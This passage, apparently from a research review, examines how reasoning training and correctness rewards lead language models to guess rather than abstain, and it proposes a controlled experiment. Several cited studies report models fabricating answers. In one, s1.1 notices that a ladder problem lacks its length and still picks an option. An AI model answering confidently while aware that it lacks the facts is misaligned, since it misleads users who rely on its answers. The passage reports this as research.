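| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 78% → 81% | 34% → 54% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | s1.1 32B | 75% → 80% | 29% → 57% |
| Tülu 3 8B, before reinforcement learning | Tülu 3 8B, final | 74% → 75% | 47% → 49% |
| Tülu 3 70B, before reinforcement learning | Tülu 3 70B, final | 79% → 79% | 33% → 34% |

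Kirichenko and colleagues report that abstention fell by an average of 24% after reasoning fine-tuning. The table shows that this figure is in percentage points, the average of a 20-point drop in one model and a 28-point drop in the other. Relative to their starting rates, the drops were 30% and 39%.

This is the strongest evidence so far that reasoning training makes models guess more. Both starting models were chat models that had learned to abstain on most of these questions. After reasoning training, both abstained far less, even though their accuracy rose. This result also fits Chowdhury's suggestion that reasoning training undoes some of the effect of other post-training.

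The correctness reward explains these results less well. The distilled Llama model and s1.1 learned to reason by fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, without reinforcement learning of their own. Tülu 3 was trained directly with a correctness reward, and its abstention fell by only 1 or 2 points. The judge in this study disagreed with human labels on 12% of a sample, so differences that small are weak evidence either way, and Tülu's reinforcement learning was probably far lighter than o3's. Still, the large falls in abstention followed imitation of worked-out solutions, which nearly always end in an answer. The reward could have contributed indirectly, since DeepSeek-R1, the source of the distilled model's examples, had been through reinforcement learning.

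The effect of size was small. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had guess rates of 34%, 36% and 32%. It is less clear whether the effect of reasoning training varies with size. Abstention fell further in the 32B model than in the 70B model, but different teams had trained them on different data. The Tülu models, trained with the same recipe at two sizes, differed by one point.

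Part of the fall may come from how the researchers ran the reasoning models. They stopped the reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and forced a reply. For s1.1, they also inserted "Final Answer:" after the reasoning, which encourages a definite answer. The chat models replied without these constraints.

In one example, the researchers kept a question about how fast the top of a sliding ladder is moving, along with its four numerical options, but deleted the text that gave the other measurements. s1.1 wrote that the ladder's length was missing, tried several possible lengths, failed to match any option, and then chose one of the options anyway. The judge found more expressions of uncertainty in both reasoning models when it could read their reasoning as well as their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models register internally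 whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) adds six pairs to the earlier two, comparing reasoning models with their chat versions on questions that lack necessary information. The chat models did better at abstaining than at answering, mostly because of four of the six chat models. The reasoning models tended to do worse at abstaining, and they wrote at least as much reasoning on the unanswerable questions as on the others.

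The fall isn't universal among reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 abstained on 66% of the unanswerable questions in *AbstentionBench*, close to GPT-4o's 69%, though the two aren't a matched pair.

Unanswerable questions also test a different ability from questions about rare facts. A model can detect from the wording of the ladder problem that information is missing. To avoid fabricating a minor politician's birthplace, it has to assess whether it has stored that fact, which the wording of the question doesn't reveal. Reasoning training could damage one of these abilities more than the other.

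One pair, Llama 3.3 70B and its distilled version, appears in both studies, so we can combine the two results to estimate error rates. Accuracy on SimpleQA fell from 21.9% for the original model to 16.9% for the distilled version. If each model had guessed at the same rate on SimpleQA as on the unanswerable questions, the error rate would have risen from about 27% to 45%. Of that 18-point rise, 16 points would come from guessing and 2 from lower accuracy. This is a big assumption, and checking it would require separate figures for right, wrong and abstained answers from a matched pair on rare facts, which none of these studies reports.

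### Thinking on and off in the same weights

Reasoning training could affect fabrication by changing a model's parameters, or through the reasoning the model writes before it answers. Switching thinking on and off in a model like Qwen3-32B tests the second effect while keeping the stored facts the same. It can't test the first, because a model that learned to guess in training may guess in both modes.

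Thinking seems to have a fairly small effect on abstention. In *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026), prompting models to reason step by step, without retraining them, lowered the accuracy of existing abstention methods by 2.6% on average. Kirichenko and colleagues gave s1.1 between 512 and 4,096 tokens for reasoning. More reasoning made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of math problems and fell on another. On science questions, o1's abstention was 63% at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. *PHANTOMBENCH*'s results for gpt-oss-20b at different effort levels were also inconclusive.

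The effect on recall is clearer. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a test built from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" They sampled up to 100 answers per question and calculated how often at least one was right.

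Thinking increased this share for every model on both tests, and nearly doubled it in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified. Weaker models gained more. The gains are surprising because most of the questions ask for a single fact, with nothing to work out. The gains were no larger on questions that needed several steps.

More varied guesses seem unlikely to be the main reason that thinking makes a correct answer more likely among a hundred attempts. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* found about half as many different answers to open-ended questions with thinking on, though with other models and tests. Gekhman and colleagues also chose their EntityQuestions templates because the answers are hard to guess.

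In experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking helped in two ways. The first experiment replaced the model's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. The words carry no information, so the gain must come largely from the extra computation the model does while processing them. On SimpleQA Verified, up to about 2,000 word pieces of filler helped, and beyond that the benefit shrank.

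In the second experiment, the researchers extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking turned off. The model did better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length. For example, with thinking off, it got the tenth king of Nepal wrong when asked without any added facts, but right when given a list of the kings before him.

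A model that recalls related facts while reasoning may invent some of them, and reasoning that includes an invented fact is more likely to end in a fabricated answer. Gekhman and colleagues used web search to check the facts in the reasoning. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of final answers were right when all the facts were right, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

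Thinking mostly helps with facts that a model has already stored. Calderon and colleagues used a test that separates storage from recall. They found that thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning-trained models had stored but couldn't recall directly, and no more than about 20% of those they hadn't stored. A small model that never stored most rare facts should therefore gain much less from thinking than one that stored them but can't recall them.

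Thinking helps on some questions and hurts on others. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) uses TriviaQA questions on which thinking clearly changes whether Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B answers correctly. It selects about 5,700 of 76,523 questions for each model, including some of both kinds. A small net change in accuracy, like the gain for Qwen3-32B in Yao and colleagues' table, can therefore hide larger changes in opposite directions.

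Reasoning models may not make full use of thinking when they recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models answered trivia questions better when told to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics or code. Skill at reasoning apparently doesn't carry over fully from mathematics to recall. The habit of always answering might not carry over fully either, though nobody has shown that the two transfer in the same way.

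Gekhman and colleagues report only right answers, so these results don't show how thinking changes the error rate. If a model gave a wrong answer where it had previously said "I don't know", the results would stay the same. Thinking could raise both accuracy and fabrication, as happened between o1 and o3 on PersonQA.

### Errors despite knowing the facts

Models give some wrong answers even when they know the relevant facts and can recall them. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions for *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, each describing a scientist and offering two names. Most of the description fits both people, but one detail rules out one of them. For instance, a description might fit both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, except that it says the person did not formulate special relativity. The researchers also asked about that detail in a separate question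 for each candidate, to check whether the model knew the relevant facts.

The table shows errors per hundred questions, calculated from the paper's results. "Known" errors are those made by a model that had answered both separate questions correctly.

| Model | Known, low thinking | Known, high thinking | Other errors, low thinking | Other errors, high thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 20.5 | 4.8 | 16.7 | 5.8 |
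| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.5 | 2.3 | 9.4 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

For DeepSeek, "low" means the non-reasoning mode and "high" the reasoning mode. At the low setting, each of the four models had learned both facts in more than half of the cases it got wrong. When the researchers supplied full profiles of both scientists, errors almost disappeared. The models could compare two people, but often failed to recall the right fact from the names alone.

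More thinking sharply reduced these errors in Claude and DeepSeek, and reduced them more than the other errors. It helped GPT-5.2 only a little, and Gemini made slightly more errors with more thinking. Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rates may understate how often it makes errors.

Low accuracy may partly reflect facts that a model knows but doesn't apply, a cause that neither of the two explanations for o4-mini includes. Thinking can reduce this kind of error. Hu and colleagues designed their questions to provoke it, so it is unclear how common it is on tests like SimpleQA. They tested leading commercial models, and they say their study doesn't cover failures to abstain or fabrication from missing knowledge. Every question asked for one of two names, and only two of the 23,400 replies gave anything else.

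## Same starting model, different reward

In *AbstentionBench*, the chat models abstained far less after reasoning training, but their developers had changed the examples, the method and the amount of training all at once. A controlled experiment can separate these by training two copies of one model with the same algorithm on the same questions, changing only which replies earn a reward. Both copies start with the same parameters and stored facts, so a large difference in guessing afterwards must come from the reward.

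Some comparisons in these studies are weaker because they compare a model before and after training. They show the effect of the whole run, including practice with the topic and the answer format, rather than the reward alone. The model also learns from its own randomly sampled attempts, so a difference of a point or two between runs may be due to chance.

### Unanswerable mathematics

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics with a correctness reward. Every question ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but that reply never earned a reward.

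To test abstention, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini make solvable problems unsolvable, usually by deleting a condition or making it vague. For example, a problem about subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2,015 became one about subsets of "some positive integers". Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewritten problems and judged 87% of it to be properly unanswerable. The final test used 246 rewritten problems that people had verified, 600 unanswerable word problems from an older set, UMWP, and 1,032 unanswerable factual questions from another, SelfAware.

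The models seldom refused even before training, and all four refused less on all three tests afterwards. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% after. After training, the only refusal rate above 9% was the smallest model's 16% on SelfAware. These rates may be slightly low because a reply counted as a refusal only if it gave "I don't know" as the final answer.

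Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which "I don't know" earned 1 and any other answer earned 0. This comparison is cleaner because both versions started from the same model and had the same kind of training. The table shows results for training without and with the unanswerable problems. The last column is a simple average calculated from the paper's five tests of solvable mathematics.

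| Model | Refused, UMWP | Refused, SelfAware | Accuracy, solvable mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 49% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 53% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 53% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 34% → 32% |

A short calculation suggests why the share of unanswerable problems matters. Suppose a model can't tell the two kinds of problem apart, a share u of the problems is unanswerable, and the model solves a solvable one with probability p. Answering then earns (1 − u)p on average and refusing earns u, so refusing pays only if

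p < u/(1 − u).

If 1% of the problems are unanswerable, the model should refuse only if its chance of solving a solvable problem is below about 1%. The threshold rises to 11% when 10% of the problems are unanswerable, and to 43% when 30% are. When half are unanswerable, a model that can't tell which ones they are should refuse everything.

In the experiments, a share of 1% had little effect, and 10% was enough for the three larger models. The 1.5B model needed 30%. At that share, it refused about 90% of the unanswerable questions and still got about 49% of the solvable ones right, so it had learned to tell the two kinds apart. It probably needed the larger share because it rarely refused at first, so training had few refusals to reward.

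### The same comparison on factual questions

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that built SimpleQA, ran the comparison on factual questions in *TruthRL*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with group relative policy optimization on the CRAG question set, then tested them on other CRAG questions and three further sets of factual questions. They always prompted the models to reason step by step and to say "I don't know" if unsure.

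One version of the reward treated abstentions as errors:

r = +1 for a correct answer, −1 for anything else.

Group relative policy optimization rescales the rewards within each group, so this gives exactly the same advantages as paying 1 and 0. It is a correctness reward on a different scale. The other version separated abstentions from errors:

r = +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention, −1 for a wrong answer.

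This three-way reward amounts to a penalty of 1 for errors, so a guess raises the expected reward only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

The table shows averages over the four question sets when the models answered from memory. The last two columns are calculated from the reported accuracy and error rates. Two baselines in the table don't use reinforcement learning. One is fine-tuned on the correct answers. The other, R-Tuning, is trained the same way, except that "I don't know" replaces the correct answer on questions the model had failed in all 256 attempts.

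| Model | Training | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstained | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none added | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | fine-tuning on answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | correctness reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 30% |
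| Qwen2.5 7B | none added | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | fine-tuning on answers | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | correctness reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 16% |

The correctness reward nearly eliminated abstention in both models. Per hundred questions, they got 5 or 6 more right and about 10 more wrong. This matches the reward explanation's prediction, including the small rise in accuracy. It also fits Chowdhury's suggestion, since both models had learned some abstention in their earlier chat training and then lost it.

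The two rewards differ only in how they treat abstentions, but Llama's error rate was 43 points higher with the correctness reward than with the three-way reward. In the same split as before, guessing accounts for about +46 points of that gap and knowledge for about −4. Limited capacity can't explain the gap, because both versions started from the same 8-billion-parameter model.

But fine-tuning on correct answers, which uses no reward, removed abstention just as completely. In *AbstentionBench*, too, the large drops in abstention came after models were trained to imitate worked-out solutions. Training that never shows or rewards abstention seems to be enough to remove it, whichever method the developer uses.

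Two older reinforcement learning methods had weaker effects. Training on human preferences left the guess rates at 73% for Llama and 80% for Qwen, close to where they started. A method that rewards refusing unknown questions lowered them to 46% and 47%.

### What abstaining costs

How many right answers a model loses by abstaining more depends on the baseline. With the three-way reward, Llama got 1.1 fewer questions right per hundred than before training, and Qwen got 4.1 fewer. Compared with the same models trained on the correctness reward, they got 5.7 and 10.0 fewer right. But the three-way reward reduced wrong answers by 43 per hundred in Llama and 58 in Qwen.

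The abstentions were selective. When Llama answered, it was right 60% of the time with the three-way reward and 37% with the correctness reward. If it had skipped questions at random, its accuracy on the rest would have stayed at about 37%.

Wei, Yang and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. If the reward for abstaining is r, answering has a higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. The next table adds this threshold to their results for Llama on CRAG. The models had search results to read in these tests, so the figures don't measure recall from memory.

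| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (correctness reward) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 (three-way reward) | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Each increase in the reward for abstaining produced more abstentions and fewer errors, which is strong evidence that the reward controls guessing. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 lost 1.1 right answers per hundred and avoided 7.5 wrong ones. Raising it to +0.5 lost another 6.1 right answers and avoided only 3.6 more wrong ones. This is roughly what we should expect, because the last increase discourages answers that have a 50% to 75% chance of being right.

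Some methods made models more cautious but reduced their accuracy much more. R-Tuning cut Llama's accuracy from memory by 12 points and Qwen's by 13. It relies on a list, drawn up before training, of questions the model didn't know, while the three-way reward depends on the results of the model's current attempts. R-Tuning also made a model abstain on questions it could have answered. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the model got 83% right before training. Afterward, it abstained on 91% and got 2% right.

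The three-way reward can fail in the same way if the program that marks the answers does it poorly. In most runs, a language model judged the answers. When Wei, Yang and colleagues replaced it with a simple rule-based check, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got practically none right. A check that rejects correct answers because of unexpected wording makes answering riskier than it should be, which may be why the model abstained so often.

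Training on unanswerable problems also lowered accuracy. In Shi and colleagues' table, average accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable. At 50%, it fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. The models trained at 50% may have refused problems they could solve, but they also had only half as many solvable problems to practise on, and the accuracy figures can't separate the two causes.

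### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how likely the answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this by adding a calibration score to the correctness reward. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence that the model states, the reward is

r = c − (q − c)².

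Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. If it states a confidence of 0.3, it scores 0.51 when right and −0.09 when wrong, for an average of 0.09. If it states 0.9, it scores 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, for an average of −0.27. A model that reports its true chance p scores p² on average, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting that answer's true chance.

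With a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, the honest model in this example would earn about −0.31 on average, but it could earn 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded penalty like theirs avoids this problem.

Since p² is never negative, even a very poor guess is worth making. The method discourages false confidence but not guessing, so the error rate is 100% minus the accuracy.

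Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with no chat training, separately on HotpotQA questions with supporting paragraphs and on mathematics. The table shows the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. "Other tests" are averages over datasets that the model didn't train on, including SimpleQA and TriviaQA.

| Trained on | Reward | Accuracy, trained task | Gap, trained task | Accuracy, other tests | Gap, other tests |
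|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics | correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | correctness and calibration | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Training with the calibration score lowered accuracy on the trained tasks by less than a point and sharply reduced the gap on both those tasks and the other tests. The resulting model also did slightly better on the other tests than a second 7B model that Damani and colleagues trained just to predict whether the answers were right. A version given some fine-tuning before the mathematics training had an even smaller gap on the other tests, 0.18, but its accuracy there was only 43.8%, lower than before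 any training.

The damage from the correctness reward looks small by comparison. On the other tests it widened the gap by 0.04 to 0.06, and part of that increase may come from how Damani and colleagues asked for the confidence. When they told the HotpotQA model trained on correctness alone to analyse its uncertainty first, its gap was 0.39, about the same as the untrained model's. The untrained model's confidence was also nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, so training could not have made it much worse at this.

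### Rewarding true steps

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, attribute hallucination to the reasoning itself. They first compared six pairs of released chat and reasoning models and found that the reasoning models hallucinated more. This comparison was observational, and four of the six reasoning models had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, without reinforcement learning of their own.

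Li and Ng's tests also measure something other than recall of rare facts. TruthfulQA asks questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions, and HalluQA, a Chinese test, scores truthfulness similarly. HaluEval-QA shows the model two answers and asks which is correct. This difference in tests may explain part of the conflict with Yao and colleagues, who also compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1. They found that R1 got more SimpleQA questions right than V3, while Li and Ng found that R1 gave fewer truthful answers on TruthfulQA (45%, compared with 53% for V3).

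The HaluEval-QA scores are hard to interpret as a measure of knowledge. A model choosing between two answers at random would be right half the time, but the distilled 7B Qwen model was right only 11.6% of the time. Ignorance can't explain a score that far below chance, so the model may have often failed to give a usable choice, or something in the test may have drawn it to the wrong answer.

Li and Ng's theory concerns how a model learns when correct answers are rare. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, if the chance p of a correct answer is small, most attempts get no reward and produce no update, while a rare success produces a large one. The variance of the update is proportional to p(1 − p). Li and Ng call this "extremely high" for small p, but p(1 − p) is then close to zero, so the variance is high only relative to the average update. The ratio of the standard deviation to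 the average is √((1 − p)/p), which is 1 when p is 50% but about 10 when p is 1%, so training on very hard questions is erratic.

They add that a model can get stuck on a confident wrong answer. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, it never earns a reward, so nothing in training pushes it to change. But the same is true of a model that abstains every time. The argument therefore explains why a correctness reward may fail to correct a fabrication, but not why it would turn abstentions into fabrications.

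Li and Ng also argue that the search for rewarded answers forces a model to keep its outputs varied, which raises the risk of fabrication. But the survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues cites several studies in which reinforcement learning narrowed the range of a model's answers, sometimes so much that training stopped working well.

Their remedy rewards true statements in the reasoning. A separate program compares each sentence with passages from Wikipedia and gives it a score f of 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. For a reply with N sentences, the reward is

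r = c + (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N)/N,

where c is again 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training also adjusts the update sentence by sentence. It discourages a false sentence in a successful reply and encourages a true sentence in an unsuccessful one.

Li and Ng trained two 7B Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 math problems. The Qwen model without chat training improved from 38% to 58% on TruthfulQA, from 48% to 83% on HaluEval-QA and from 40% to 52% on HalluQA. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 65% to 90%. The other two models also improved on all four tests.

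These figures compare each model with itself before training, so they combine the effects of the new reward and the extra training. For one model, Li and Ng also ran the same training with only the correctness reward, and the version with the sentence scores did better on HaluEval-QA and on a mathematics test. They plot this comparison without giving exact final scores. They don't report abstention for any version, and their reward gives no credit for a plain "I don't know", so the results can't show whether a model guesses less when it lacks a fact.

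### From mathematics to facts

The clearest result, the loss of abstention in *TruthRL*, came from training on factual questions. There is weaker evidence that models that learn to guess from training on mathematics also guess on factual questions.

Shi and colleagues trained only on mathematics, and refusals also fell on SelfAware's factual questions. But these include questions like "where are all aliens located?", which a model can recognize as unanswerable from the wording alone, without judging whether it knows the answer. The high refusal rates after training with unanswerable problems are also ambiguous, because all the answerable questions in the study were mathematical. A model that refused 99% of SelfAware might have refused ordinary factual questions as well.

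Damani and colleagues' evaluation of their mathematics-trained model comes closer to testing recall, because its other tests include SimpleQA and TriviaQA. On those tests, the correctness reward raised accuracy by about 5 points and made the model's confidence only slightly less reliable. The model had to answer every question, so the tests could not show any effect on abstention.

*TruthRL* tested the opposite direction, from factual training to mathematics. After factual training with the three-way reward, a model's abstention on GSM8K rose from 0.7% to 2.7%, and its guess rate fell from 96% to 82%. Some caution carried over to mathematics, but the effect was far smaller than on factual questions. If guessing carries over from mathematics to factual questions just as weakly, mathematics training alone would affect factual answers much less than the first *TruthRL* table suggests.

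### Whether small models are affected more

None of these experiments is a good test of whether a correctness reward encourages more guessing in a small model than in a large one. In *TruthRL*, only the 7B and 8B models were trained with that reward. Shi and colleagues' models ranged from 1.5B to 8B, but all refused so rarely after training that any difference between sizes would be hard to see. The 1.5B model was also a mathematics specialist, so it differed from the others in more than size.

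*TruthRL* compares model sizes under the three-way reward, again with search results available. The guess rates and accuracies below are calculated from the reported scores.

| Model | Guess rate before | Guess rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 83% | 26% | 45% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75% | 35% | 49% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 62% | 44% | 56% | 58% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85% | 42% | 47% | 49% |
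| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 45% | 49% | 57% |

The smallest Qwen model guessed most before training and least afterwards, so its size didn't prevent it from learning to abstain. But its accuracy fell by 7 points, while the larger Qwen models gained slightly. Guo and Li's theorem suggests a similar loss, because a model with too little memory has to withhold some answers it knows. The 3B Llama model gained 2 points, though, so the loss isn't inevitable at that size.

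### What this can tell us about o4-mini

The experiments show that a correctness reward can produce a model that almost never abstains. They can't show that this happened to o4-mini, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed its training. The experiments were also much smaller than OpenAI's training runs. Shi and colleagues' runs on their larger models took about 150 hours of processor time. OpenAI may also have added training that counteracts guessing.

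The change from o1 to o3 resembles the effect of the correctness reward in *TruthRL*. About 41% of o3's extra attempts on PersonQA were right, compared with 31% and 39% of the extra attempts by the two models in *TruthRL*. But better recall combined with more willingness to answer could produce the same pattern, whatever the reward.

o4-mini's guess rate of 99% on SimpleQA also matches the rates of 99% and 100% after training with a correctness reward. That match is weak evidence about its cause. Fine-tuning on answers, with no reward at all, also produced a guess rate of 100%, and GPT-4o-mini had a rate of 99% on SimpleQA without any reasoning training.

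## A comparison that would separate the two causes

The experiments on rewards held model size fixed, and the comparisons between model sizes did not control for rewards. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to vary both in one experiment, using a factorial design with a model for each combination of size and rewards.

### Six models from two starting points

The experiment starts with two base models trained on the same text, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. Both get the same chat training, which includes some replies of "I don't know" so that the researchers can see whether reasoning training makes the models abstain less. The researchers then make two copies of each chat model and train them to reason, using the same worked-out solutions and the same problems. One copy is rewarded for correctness. The other is trained with a reward that penalizes a wrong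 answer more than an abstention. Including the original chat models, there are six models, three of each size.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Small chat model and large chat model | Size, without reasoning training |
| Chat model and correctness-reward model of the same size | Reasoning training as a whole |
| Correctness-reward model and penalty model of the same size | The reward alone |
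| The change from chat to correctness reward in the small model, and the same change in the large one | Whether reasoning training affects small models more |

The researchers should also save a copy of each model after training on the worked-out solutions and before reinforcement learning. In *TruthRL*, fine-tuning on correct answers removed abstention without any reward, so a rise in guessing might already be complete by then.

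The last comparison in the table measures the interaction, or how much the effect of training depends on size. This matters because o4-mini is both small and trained to reason, and its fabrication could come from the combination. The same training problems are harder for a small model, so it has more chances to guess.

The text used for fine-tuning could have a similar effect. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on different sets of replies to the same prompts. Each set included 302 refusals, but the sets differed in the share of factual claims the base model already knew and, somewhat, in the number of claims. When asked for biographies of 500 people, the model refused 214 times after training on known claims only, 13 times when half the claims were known, and 4 times when none were. A small model knows fewer of the claims in any given text,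 so the same fine-tuning could teach it to guess more than it teaches a large one.

### Why simpler comparisons fall short

Comparing o4-mini with a small chat model from another family would be much cheaper, but the two would have learned from different text. The Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data, show how much this can matter. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy on PopQA, a test of short questions about people, works and places. The OLMo 2 7B chat model got 25.5% right, and its Olmo 3 successor got 14.1%. The 32B Olmo 3 chat model got 25.0%. The drop between generations at 7B was therefore about as large as the gain from 7B to 32B within Olmo 3.

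A different problem arises with a reasoning model of the right size from another developer, because its rewards differ or are unknown. DeepSeek's distilled 32B model had no reinforcement learning of its own, while the 32B Olmo 3 reasoning model went through fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

Models from one family can still differ in more than size. Developers may train the small ones on a larger one's outputs, and Ettinger and colleagues think this is the main reason that Qwen's small models beat Olmo 3 7B on tests of knowledge. Small models also tend to get more training text per parameter. Olmo 3 7B was pre-trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, or about 840 per parameter, and the 32B model on 5.5 trillion, or about 170. It is better to train both sizes on the same text than to equalize the amount per parameter. Equalizing it would expose the small model to each fact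 about a fifth as often, so it would learn less for a reason other than its capacity.

Preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, also has to be the same for all six models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that this stage alone more than doubled how often Olmo 3 7B agreed with users sycophantically. If preference tuning can change sycophancy that much, it could also change how often a model abstains.

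### What to measure

The results table should have separate columns for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) notes that studies of abstention training typically report a single score, such as accuracy or the hallucination rate. Replies that hit the length limit before giving an answer should also have their own column, since leaving them out made the results for gpt-oss-20b at higher reasoning effort impossible to interpret.

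The questions should cover common and rare facts, sorted by how many documents in the training text contain both the subject and the answer. Counting these documents requires open training data. If the capacity explanation is right, the large model's advantage should be greatest for moderately common facts, because both models will answer correctly on the most common facts and neither will on the rarest. If the advantage were the same at every frequency, the cause would probably be something other than storage.

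Each model should also take the test again with instructions to always give its best answer, perhaps answering each question 20 times with some randomness in the sampling. A model that abstains in the ordinary run may still know the answer, and the forced run would reveal this. Becker and colleagues use a similar method to estimate what a base model knows. They write five differently worded questions about each claim and sample two answers to each. They count the claim as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. Rewording the questions gives some protection against lucky guesses, but requiring most answers to be right, as Calderon and colleagues did, would be safer.

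With both runs, the researchers can count how often each model guesses on questions it can't answer and how often it declines questions it can answer. They can also compare guessing on only the questions that all six models fail in the forced run. Otherwise, they would be comparing small models' guesses with large models' guesses on harder questions.

Using invented names would achieve the same thing without a forced run. Jung and Gonen's names would need to be checked again, because the two searched an older collection of text than the one used for Olmo 3. Their raters found the invented events, works and places less specific than real rare ones but saw no such difference for terms, so the invented terms may be the better test.

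All six models must get the same instructions about abstaining, because these instructions can greatly change how often a model fabricates. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), three OpenAI models fabricated on 30% to 50% of the items by default. An instruction to abstain when unsure reduced this to zero for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and to 6% for the older GPT-3.5-turbo. On a harder set of questions, the two newer models always abstained when told to, but GPT-3.5-turbo abstained only 62% of the time.

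Even identical instructions can favour one model over another. Reinforcement learning raised Olmo 3 7B's score on an instruction-following test from 76% to 88%, so a reasoning model might abstain more because it follows instructions better. Running the test with and without the instruction to abstain would help to separate this effect from a tendency to abstain without being told to.

Switching a model's thinking on and off is a useful addition to comparing models with and without reasoning training, but it can't replace that comparison, because a habit learned in training can persist in both modes. *HalluWorld* (2026), which tests models on questions about a simulated grid world, found that GPT-5.5's overall hallucination rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% whether reasoning was off or set to any of three effort levels.

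### How many questions, and how many training runs

Suppose the test has 4,326 questions, as SimpleQA does, and a rate near 50%. The standard error of one model's rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 4,326) = 0.76 percentage points.

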